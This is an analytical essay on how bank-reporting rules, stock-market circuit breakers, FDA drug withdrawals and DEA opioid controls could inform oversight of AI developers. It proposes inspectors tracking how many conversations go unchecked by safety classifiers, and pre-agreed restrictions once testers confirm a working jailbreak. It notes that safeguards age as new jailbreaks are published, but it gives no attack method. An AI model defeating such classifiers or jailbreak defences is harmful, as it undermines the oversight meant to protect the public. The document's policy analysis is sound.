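Law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful suspicious-transaction reports are, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. FinCEN's best figures come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority. They searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 88.6% of the cases they opened had a main subject who already appeared in some Bank Secrecy Act filing. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. The reports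 therefore help mostly with people investigators already suspect for other reasons.

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, converts the percentages into counts. Anthony estimates from earlier years that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations, so 11.7% is about 308. Suspicious activity reports started 89.3% of those, or about 275. Anthony compares the 275 with all 28.7 million filings, but most of these are automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000. It is fairer to compare it with the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which gives one investigation for about every 17,500 reports. Even that ratio understates the reports' value, because it covers only one agency. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank filings in the same year, though FinCEN does not say in how many cases a filing came first.

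In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks said that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so they dismissed about 96% of the alerts. Among banks that kept records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want to file fewer reports, and the 4% figure leaves out investigators who read a report in the database without contacting the bank. The figure still suggests that most reports lead to no follow-up that the bank can see, and it is the nearest thing to a measure of false alarms.

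### Reporting out of fear

Banks have good reason to file too many suspicious-transaction reports. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters had never heard of an institution being punished for filing too many, only for filing late or not at all.

The economist Előd Takáts worked out the consequences in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). A simplified version takes two lines. Suppose that filing a report costs the bank c, and that failing to report a real launderer costs it an expected fine of F. If p is the chance that a customer is laundering money, the bank will file whenever

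p × F > c, or p > c/F

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100 and failing to report a guilty customer brings a $1 million fine. The bank then saves money by reporting anyone with more than a one in 10,000 chance of guilt. A tenfold increase in the fine lowers that threshold to one in 100,000. The government sees only whether the bank filed, not the probability of guilt, so each extra report makes the others less informative, and reports would carry no information if the bank filed one on every customer.

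Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would raise the reporting threshold to one in 100. The threat of a fine would still be necessary, because without it the bank would save money by not monitoring anyone.

Italian evidence suggests that supervision need not have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that Italian authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspected banks later filed more reports, including more high-quality ones. The effect came from inspections that led to further action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand. Gara and colleagues had too little data to separate the effect of letters from that of fines, so their result does not refute Takáts's warning about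 excessive fines. Both findings could hold if inspections make banks look harder for suspicious transactions while ruinous penalties lead them to report everyone.

For AI, this favours inspecting a developer's methods over fining it heavily for each dangerous user it fails to report.

### Lighter rules in 2025 and 2026

The Treasury now agrees with much of the banks' complaint. In *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, Hurley (2025) told compliance specialists that regulatory pressure had produced more and more reports of little use. He also complained that the instructions for completing a report ran to 170 pages.

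In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators published guidance to reduce the work of reporting suspicious activity. A bank need not report cash transactions near the $10,000 reporting threshold unless it has reason to suspect evasion, and need not automatically review a customer again after filing a report, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. It also need not document a decision not to file, as Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* explains. But an inspector looking for missed AI misuse would need records of decisions not to report, such as the disputed one in the Tumbler Ridge case.

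FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed a broader reform in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July, but it was still a proposal in late October. Banks would concentrate on their riskiest customers, and under the Federal Reserve's version supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) notes that the regulators accept in the April proposal that no bank can detect everything. If enforcement changes to match, the expected fine for a single miss will fall, which is the direction Takáts recommended.

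Other changes reduce the information that reaches the government or the banks. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. In November it proposed to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from identifying a company's owners again each time the company opens an account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

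Hurley also asked the audience how to stop chief executives from pocketing the savings from lighter rules. The Treasury had a recent reason to worry that they would.

### TD Bank's flat budget

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The IRS published the Justice Department's account in *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

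Senior executives had imposed what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant its budget could not rise from year to year, although profits and risks were growing. To save money, the bank postponed or cancelled work on its monitoring system. From 2014 until late 2022 it added no new patterns for its software to look for. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion.

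Criminals noticed, and three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep the transactions going. Another withdrew its money from cash machines in Colombia with the help of five bank employees. The bank was also slow to close accounts, and more than $5 billion passed through ones it had already decided to close.

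The legal duty to report and the protection from lawsuits were in force throughout, but neither helped much because the bank had not paid for the monitoring that would have produced the reports. The bank's bias was in its budget rather than in any single decision about a customer, so a rule about individual reports could not correct it. xAI's tiny safety team raises the same concern.

The regulators were also at fault. They detected the problem quickly enough and repeatedly told TD Bank about weaknesses in its monitoring over the decade, but they were very slow to make the bank fix them. The penalties totalled about $3.09 billion across all the agencies, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), but they came so late that an executive who held down the budget in 2014 could have retired long before.

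Still, the public knows the 92% figure only because investigators had the power to obtain it. An inspector of AI developers could ask every year for the equivalent figure, the share of conversations that no safety classifier checks.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges can stop trading with almost no delay because they decide in advance what will trigger a halt. American exchanges adopted these rules, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 23% in a day. The current version dates from 2013 and uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the index falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% from the same close stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

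The exchanges wrote these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, approved them after public comment. People could debate for months whether 7% was the right threshold. Because the SEC does its part before an emergency begins, the exchanges' computers can apply the rules on the day without anyone having to debate them, call an official or judge why prices are falling.

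In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7% breaker stopped trading on four days.

| Date | Halt (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., as the market opened | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Trading stopped and restarted as planned each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four days and reported in 2021 that the breakers had worked as intended. It found no significant sign of a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. However, the group was partly judging its own members' rules, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pauses. On two of the days the market fell considerably further after reopening. There is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that it calms people.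 None of the falls reached 13%, so March 2020 did not test the upper limits.

China had shown four years earlier that a fast rule can still be badly designed. In January 2016 it introduced circuit breakers that paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Because the two limits were so close together, traders returning from the pause had a strong reason to sell immediately, before the market closed. It closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then withdrew the rule. An automatic restriction on an AI model would need the same kind of trial and revision, preferably before anyone depended on it.

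### Ten days for one company's shares

The SEC can also suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days, without a hearing, if it judges that the public interest and the protection of investors require it.

In March 2020, for example, the SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies, a tiny company that had published no accounts for years. Investors had been buying its shares because they confused it with Zoom Video Communications, the maker of the video-call software. To suspend trading, the SEC only had to find that investors lacked reliable information, not prove fraud.

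The ten-day limit on SEC trading suspensions compensates for the lack of a hearing. For a time the SEC got around the limit by issuing one suspension after another, and kept one company's shares off the market for more than a year. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same grounds. But even a short suspension can do lasting damage, because brokers cannot automatically resume quoting a stock that trades outside the main exchanges, so some of these shares hardly trade again.

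This is close to the interim power that Ofcom wanted after the Grok case. An agency can act on suspicion, but must then find better evidence or lift the order. For a hosted AI model, the same arrangement would limit the harm from a mistaken order, provided customers had not moved to a competitor in the meantime.

### Madoff and the unmade phone call

An agency with these powers still has to know when to use them. Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. It collapsed in December 2008, when clients believed they had about $65 billion with Madoff. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed the fraud and reported in August 2009.

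Kotz found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. The most detailed complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a specialist in financial derivatives who had tried to reproduce Madoff's steady returns and concluded that they were impossible. The 2005 version of his complaint listed about thirty warning signs, including that Madoff's supposed strategy required more stock-index options than existed. Markopolos had no access to Madoff's books but recognized the problem because he knew how options work.

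The SEC's staff had the access they needed but lacked the knowledge to use it. Many were inexperienced, and Kotz found that they did not understand the complaint well enough to pursue its central claim. They caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his implausible explanations. Two SEC offices examined his firm at the same time and did not know it until Madoff told them.

The simplest check was to ask someone outside Madoff's firm whether the trades had happened. In 2004 examiners drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought reviewing the data would take too long. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the firm's account number at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares for brokers, and expected to be caught within days, but nobody made the right inquiry. Kotz later compared the records for a date in 2005. One client fund's statement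 showed about $2.5 billion in shares of large companies, but Madoff's firm held less than $18 million of them at the depository.

Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to Madoff had influenced the examiners or investigators. In terms of the delegation formula, the agency had little bias but a great deal of uncertainty, which it could have reduced with a phone call. Similarly, access to a developer's chat records would not by itself make an agency competent to judge them.

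A private monitor failed in the same case. JPMorgan Chase, which held Madoff's main account, told the British authorities in October 2008 that the returns looked too good to be true, but it filed no suspicious activity report in the United States. In 2014 it paid $1.7 billion to settle criminal charges over its failures. Moving the decision between the bank and the agency would not have saved Madoff's investors unless someone who understood options read the file.

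### Dollars and prompts

These arrangements depend on standard units of measurement, which AI prompts lack. A $9,500 deposit is the same at every bank, so software can add two of them and compare the $19,000 total with a limit. The 7% breaker works because everyone agrees on the level of the S&P 500. With prompts, the water utility's engineer and its intruder may type the same words, and two requests to different developers may look harmless until somebody reads them together.

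The difference is smaller for suspicious activity reports than for trading halts. A bank must also judge whether a payment makes sense for a particular customer, and its software filters out some cases and flags others for people to interpret. But a payment record shows little beyond the amount, date and parties, while a chatbot conversation may include details of a user's illness, marriage or unfinished novel. A FinCEN for AI would need to read far more private material to judge cases as well.

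Some features of misuse can still be counted. A limit on sudden surges might have stopped Grok's flood of images on the first or second day instead of the eighth, but it would also have stopped a surge of harmless images. Counting suspicious techniques would not have singled out the espionage group.

Developers and agencies could still decide their response in advance, as exchanges do with circuit breakers. They could agree that if independent testers confirm a jailbreak that yields working instructions for a serious attack, the developer will restrict the model within hours, with a fixed date for review. The testers would have to use judgment and could be wrong, but developers and agencies would not have to start negotiating over revenue, legal powers and who is in charge after learning of the danger.

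## The Food and Drug Administration: taking a medicine off the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has no numerical threshold for taking one off the market. Stock exchanges, by contrast, can agree years in advance to stop trading after a 7% fall. FDA staff have to judge whether a medicine does more harm than good, and then usually have to persuade the manufacturer to withdraw it. The agency has the most power before a medicine goes on sale, because nobody can sell a new one without its approval, whereas American law requires no such approval for an AI model.

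### What the agency knows

A manufacturer seeking approval must submit the results of its trials, normally including data on each patient, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis instead of relying on the company's. But the company designs the trials, and most are too small to reveal a rare side effect. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one such death.

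During a trial, a company must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days. Doctors and patients can send reports too, but most don't have to. The reports go into a database called the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System.

The database is good at revealing unusual harms. In early 2025 it produced a warning signal about fatal liver damage in patients given the gene therapy Elevidys (FDA, 2025). It is much worse at revealing an increase in a common problem such as heart attacks. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack may not suspect a painkiller, and the database doesn't show how many people took the same painkiller without harm.

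The Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law, helps fill this gap. Insurers and health-care organizations keep their own records, which cover more than 100 million people. The FDA sends them a question, such as how many users of two rival drugs had heart attacks, and they run the analysis and return the totals. An AI agency could send developers questions the same way and receive totals instead of users' conversations. It would first need agreed definitions of misuse, whereas Sentinel can rely on the standard codes doctors already use to record diagnoses.

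### Asking, ordering and suspending

For most medicines, the FDA can only request a recall. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug centre, told a House hearing that the agency had no general power to order drug recalls, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA Official Laments to Congress*. MedShadow's *Drug Recalls in America* explains that the agency can take legal action if the manufacturer refuses. This may mean asking a court to seize the stock or forbid sales.

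Congress has made exceptions that let the FDA order recalls of vaccines and medical devices, and in 2018 the opioid crisis led it to add some drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* (2018). Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360bbb–8d*, the agency can order companies to stop distributing a controlled substance immediately if it would probably cause death or serious harm. The agency must first give the company a chance to consult with it, and must offer a hearing within ten days of the order. It then has to cancel the order, extend it to a fixed date or turn it into a recall. It can't order a recall if that would endanger health more than leaving the drug in use.

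The health secretary has a broader emergency power to suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, cannot delegate this power to the FDA's scientists. In 1977 Joseph Califano became the first secretary to use it, suspending approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood.

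In *Memorandum and Order*, federal judge Corcoran set out how long this "immediate" suspension took. The FDA's advisers had voted unanimously in October 1976 to remove phenformin. A consumer group petitioned for suspension on 22 April 1977, the FDA held a public hearing in May, and Califano issued the order on 25 July, 94 days after the petition. He gave patients another 90 days to change treatment. The FDA estimated that the drug was killing 4 to 60 people a month, so roughly 12 to 185 people may have died between the petition and the order. Ordinary withdrawal would have taken another six to twelve months.

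Doctors and patients sued, arguing that a danger known for so long could not be imminent. Corcoran ruled that the secretary did not have to wait for a crisis and could act if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could finish. The precedent also gave later officials a reason not to act. According to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, a later secretary declined to suspend two painkillers because the risk of death from the blood disorders they caused was below the level found unacceptable for phenformin.

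The FDA ordinarily proposes withdrawal, gives its reasons and offers the manufacturer a hearing. This process is slow, so companies often have time to withdraw a product themselves or contest the withdrawal.

### Vioxx: four and a half years of warnings

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The published article included only 17 of the 20 because the other three happened after a cut-off date, but the FDA had data on all 20.

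Merck explained the results by saying that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001 and wanted doctors to know about them, but the new label did not appear until April 2002. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, later told the Senate that the agency could not dictate the wording and had to negotiate it with Merck. Vioxx was earning Merck about $2.5 billion a year by 2003, which gave the company a strong reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame the drug.

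Two studies settled the matter in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues examined the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. They found that patients on high doses of Vioxx were more than three times as likely to develop serious heart disease as patients on a rival drug, celecoxib. Then a trial that did include a placebo, testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking Vioxx as among those taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September, about a week after the trial's safety board advised stopping the trial.

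Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Spread evenly over the 64 months of sales, that is about 1,400 to 2,200 a month. The estimate is rough because it applies risks measured in trials to millions of ordinary patients, but even a much lower figure would mean many extra cases during the fourteen months of negotiation over the label. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further safety studies.

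### Makena: the right to a hearing

In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on indirect evidence while it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The results of that trial, which included 1,708 women, came out in 2019. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

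The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and its drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The manufacturer asked for a hearing and argued that the second trial, which recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine, had included too few of the high-risk American women who seemed to benefit in the first. The hearing took place in October 2022, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the drug centre's proposal.

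Makena stayed on sale throughout, and women kept receiving weekly injections with no proven benefit. Nobody had found a danger comparable to that of Vioxx, so each month of delay did less harm than it had in that case. The manufacturer's argument deserved consideration, since wrongly withdrawing the only approved treatment would have hurt women at high risk, but the FDA could have tested it at a hearing within a few months. In December 2022 Congress simplified the procedure for withdrawing drugs with accelerated approval.

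### Elevidys: ten days in July

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. It is a single infusion of a harmless virus that carries a gene into the patient's cells. In June 2025, after two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure, the manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who couldn't walk. It continued to supply the treatment for those who could.

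A third patient then died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy that used the same virus. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys, but the company refused. The agency announced the refusal the same day, halted several of Sarepta's trials, and withdrew a designation that could have helped it win approval for related products, according to the FDA. The Associated Press called the refusal "highly unusual".

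Sarepta (2025) gave its reasons in a letter to patients' families, saying that the trial had involved a different disease, dose and manufacturing process, and that there was no new safety information about patients who could walk. The company thought families and their doctors should keep the choice, and complained that it had learned of the FDA's request from the media. The FDA was concerned that the shared virus might be causing the liver failure, in which case the differences between the products would matter less.

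Sarepta gave in three days later. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company wanted to keep a good working relationship with the agency. The pause took effect at the close of business on 22 July, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025). The FDA had issued no order, but it would decide the future of Sarepta's other products for years. An agency with such continuing power can get a quick response to a request, at least from a company that needs further approvals.

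On 28 July the FDA told Sarepta it could resume shipping Elevidys to patients who could walk. According to a Sarepta press release (2025), the agency had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil. Fierce Pharma's *Vinay Prasad departs FDA amid conservative criticism, controversy over Sarepta gene therapy* notes that the agency offered no conclusions about the three deaths that prompted its original request.

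By then the dispute had become political. The activist Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum had campaigned against Vinay Prasad, who oversaw gene therapies at the FDA, and Prasad left within two days of the reversal, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025). Senator Ron Johnson had taken his objections directly to President Trump, according to CEPR, a left-leaning research centre. Three unnamed sources in News India Times' *What the ouster of a top FDA regulator shows* said the White House had directed Prasad's removal. On 9 August the health department announced that Prasad would return at the FDA's request, according to *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA* (Cohrs Zhang, 2025).

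The evidence that politics drove Prasad from his job is stronger than the evidence that it produced the wrong rule for patients taking Elevidys. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told Inside Health Policy, in *Prasad Leaves FDA After Sarepta Furor, Conservative Backlash*, that critics had overturned a decision Prasad believed was based on science. But none of the three patients who died could walk, so resuming treatment for those who could was defensible on the evidence. In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk, a limit it had requested on 18 July and Sarepta had observed since June. The FDA also added its most prominent type of warning and required a study of 200 patients.

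The table compares how long each product stayed on sale after the first strong warning.

| Product | First strong warning | End of general sales | Interval | Who ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | October 1976, advisers' vote | October 1977 | One year | Health secretary |
| Vioxx | March 2000, arthritis trial | September 2004 | Four and a half years | Merck |
| Makena | March 2019, failed trial | April 2023 | Four years | FDA |
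| Elevidys, for patients unable to walk | Early 2025, reports of liver failure | June 2025 | A few months | Sarepta |

The manufacturer ended sales in both the slowest case and the fastest, so who made the final decision can't explain the difference in speed. Liver failure soon after an infusion of Elevidys is hard to blame on anything else, while Merck had a plausible rival explanation for the heart attacks. A developer may likewise respond quickly to misuse that nobody can dispute, as Anthropic did with the hackers, and slowly when the evidence allows an explanation that suits the developer.

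### Fees, deadlines and advisers

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the FDA has committed to deadlines. According to a 2022 estimate, fees fund 65% of the agency's drug programme. They supply a little under half of the whole agency's budget, although the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, cites the 65% figure for all of the FDA's work.

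AI Now is also concerned about how the agency and industry negotiate the terms, which they do every five years. The FDA reports back on whether it met its deadlines, and it meets companies far more often than it meets the public. But the arrangement has a reasonable defence. A company owes its application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so no single company can buy a decision. Before 1992, reviews often took more than two years. An agency funded only by taxpayers would also depend more on politicians.

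In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, which suggests that reviewers hurried. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to about 28.

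FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant link. Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a longer study in 2012. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would produce some of the same pattern even if reviewers didn't rush. The finding is a good reason to be careful with deadlines for testing AI models, but it doesn't show that the fees themselves made reviewers favour industry.

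The votes of outside advisers are more direct evidence. In February 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 that the painkiller Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The New York Times found that ten of the 32 members had recently consulted for makers of such drugs. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 in favour, while the other 22 had voted 14 to 8 against. The ten may have been honest experts whose work had given them a higher opinion of the drugs, and companies do seek out such experts.

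### The cost of caution

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the FDA is biased the other way. In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), he studied a 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been worse than those that reached the market, and estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

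Officials have a stronger incentive to avoid approving dangerous drugs than to avoid delaying useful ones, because an official who approves a dangerous drug may face its victims at a congressional hearing, while patients who die waiting for a useful one seldom know it exists. Wrongful restriction of AI is hard to notice for the same reason.

Critics answered that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it also fell, though less steeply, in Britain, which had no such law at the time. The comparison suggests that the law caused some of the decline but not all of it. Companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Trials that prove a drug works help doctors choose between treatments, but that benefit is hard to measure, as is the value of drugs that nobody developed.

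The people harmed by caution are sometimes visible, as the Elevidys case shows. Duchenne families are organized, know which treatment they stand to lose, and have little time to wait. When the FDA reversed its request, it called the patient community "an important voice". An agency may be too cautious about drugs that nobody is waiting for and too lenient about those with a determined group of patients behind them, which a single estimate of its bias would hide.

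### Fewer people to judge

The FDA has lost many staff since the beginning of 2025. The government dismissed about 3,500 in April 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop*, and others resigned or retired. Total staff fell by 19%, from 20,912 to 16,901, according to figures published by the Partnership to End Addiction. FDA's *Net Hiring Data* lists staffing changes in the two centres that review medicines.

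| Centre | September 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 | Change over the 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6,044 | 4,951 | 4,888 | −19% |
| Vaccines, gene therapies and other biologics | 1,373 | 1,149 | 1,122 | −18% |

The health department said it had spared the scientists who review products, but Hogan Lovells' *FDA reduction-in-force expected to impact drug, biologic review and regulation* notes that the department dismissed their support staff. The law firm expected the cuts to affect safety warnings and recall notices. The department later reversed hundreds of dismissals, and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., admitted that more than 2,000 dismissals across the department had been mistakes, according to BioSpace's *CDER Employees Leave FDA in Droves Amid HHS Overhaul*. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000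 open jobs in November 2026.

The FDA's leadership is unsettled too. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026. His acting successor left on 4 December, and Sara Brenner took over as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post in November, after support among Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026).

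An agency's advantages over a company can therefore disappear within a year or two. Losing experienced staff makes its judgments less certain, and acting leaders who can be replaced at any time cannot easily resist a minister or a president. Replacements may also have ties to industry. One recent acting head of the biologics centre had spent 22 years at Merck, according to AgencyIQ's *More FDA leaders are departing*. Anyone comparing developers with a new AI agency should not assume that the agency will keep its original staff.

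### Where medicines and models differ

A drug's side effects stay the same whatever warning the FDA puts on the label, but people who misuse AI models change their methods in response to safeguards. A test that finds a model safe in March may be out of date in April, even if the model hasn't changed, because someone has published a new jailbreak. Approval before release would therefore need continuing tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards.

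Collecting the kind of evidence used to judge drugs would also take too long for AI. Makena's second trial reported eight years after the FDA approved the drug, and the dispute over the result lasted almost four more. Developers replace their leading models within months. By the time an agency had proof of that quality, few people would usually still be using the model it was ruling on.

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, and switch it back on if the alarm was false, whereas Califano had to give phenformin patients 90 days to change treatment. A short precautionary pause should therefore do less harm with most hosted models than with most medicines, except where customers such as hospitals or the water utility have come to rely on the model. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, just as no one can remove Elevidys from a patient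 after the infusion.

The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. Sarepta could argue that families should choose for themselves because their own sons would receive both the benefit and the danger. When someone uses a model to attack a water supply, the people who drink the water have not consented to the risk, so a developer cannot defend access by citing its customers' informed consent.

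## Opioid shipments: distributors and the Drug Enforcement Administration

Opioid painkillers are a closer parallel to AI models than most medicines are, because much of the harm comes from people who misuse them on purpose. Oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain, but they are addictive, and a user can crush a slow-release tablet to get the whole dose at once. From the late 1990s, American distributors delivered huge numbers of these pills to pharmacies that supplied addicts and dealers. The distributors had a legal duty to spot suspicious customers, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, could immediately stop any of them from trading. More than 300,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 2000 and 2017, although heroin and illegally made fentanyl caused a growing share of the later deaths.

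Distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies and hospitals. Three of them, AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson, control about 85% of the American supply. A distributor sees what a pharmacy orders but not what happens to the pills afterwards, much as an AI developer sees a request but not what the user does with the answer.

### A duty to report and a power to suspend

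The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 is meant to keep dangerous drugs out of the illegal market while ensuring that patients can still get them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018). Everyone who makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses these drugs needs a DEA registration, and about 1.7 million people and businesses have one.

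A distributor must have a system for spotting suspicious orders, report those orders to the DEA, and not ship them. Orders are suspicious if they are of unusual size or frequency or depart substantially from a normal pattern. Many distributors set a monthly threshold for each pharmacy and treat any order that exceeds it as suspicious.

The DEA can see shipments across the whole market through its ARCOS database, which receives reports of about 90 million transactions a year from some 1,100 manufacturers and distributors. The agency can combine orders that a pharmacy has split among several suppliers, as FinCEN can combine reports from banks.

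If the DEA suspects a registrant, it normally issues an order to show cause, which starts a case before one of the agency's judges. The registrant can keep trading until the DEA's administrator makes a final decision. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, that decision came an average of 302 days after the judge's recommendation. An immediate suspension order stops the registrant from trading before the hearing. To issue one, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2019) explained, the DEA must show an "imminent danger to the public health or safety", a test similar to the one Califano applied to phenformin.

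### Millions of pills for small towns

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) traced shipments to West Virginia, the state with the highest rate of overdose deaths. Over ten years, distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people, or nearly two pills a day for every resident. One pharmacy in Kermit, population 406, received almost 9 million in two years. Customers also came from elsewhere, so these ratios overstate what residents took, but they were a clear reason to investigate.

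Comparing pharmacies would also have shown the problem. The Kermit pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1, received more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2006 and 2012. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same area each received 1.5 to 2.7 million doses over a longer period.

The distributors had limits but often did not enforce them. In 2007 McKesson shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, 36 times the threshold in its own monitoring programme. In June 2008 Cardinal raised the hydrocodone threshold for a Williamson pharmacy five times in two weeks, to 155,000 doses a month, and its files contain no explanation. The pharmacy never reached the new threshold in the nearly three years it was in force, so it could not have flagged any of the pharmacy's orders.

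Reporting was just as uneven. McKesson sent the DEA no suspicious-order reports about West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, then sent more than 10,000 over the next four and a half years. AmerisourceBergen reported suspicious orders but shipped them anyway until July 2007. It dropped one pharmacy in 2009 after reporting 36 of that pharmacy's orders in a month, yet it supplied another for almost a year after reporting 109 of its orders in five months.

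A distributor that cut off a pharmacy often lost the business to a competitor. In 2015, the regional distributor H.D. Smith took back a former customer that two other wholesalers had recently dropped, one of them because of the customer's hydrocodone orders. One strict distributor could do little alone, just as one AI developer can do little alone when the users it bans move to another model. Penalties were also small compared with sales. In 2008, McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle claims about its reporting, when its annual revenue was about $100 billion.

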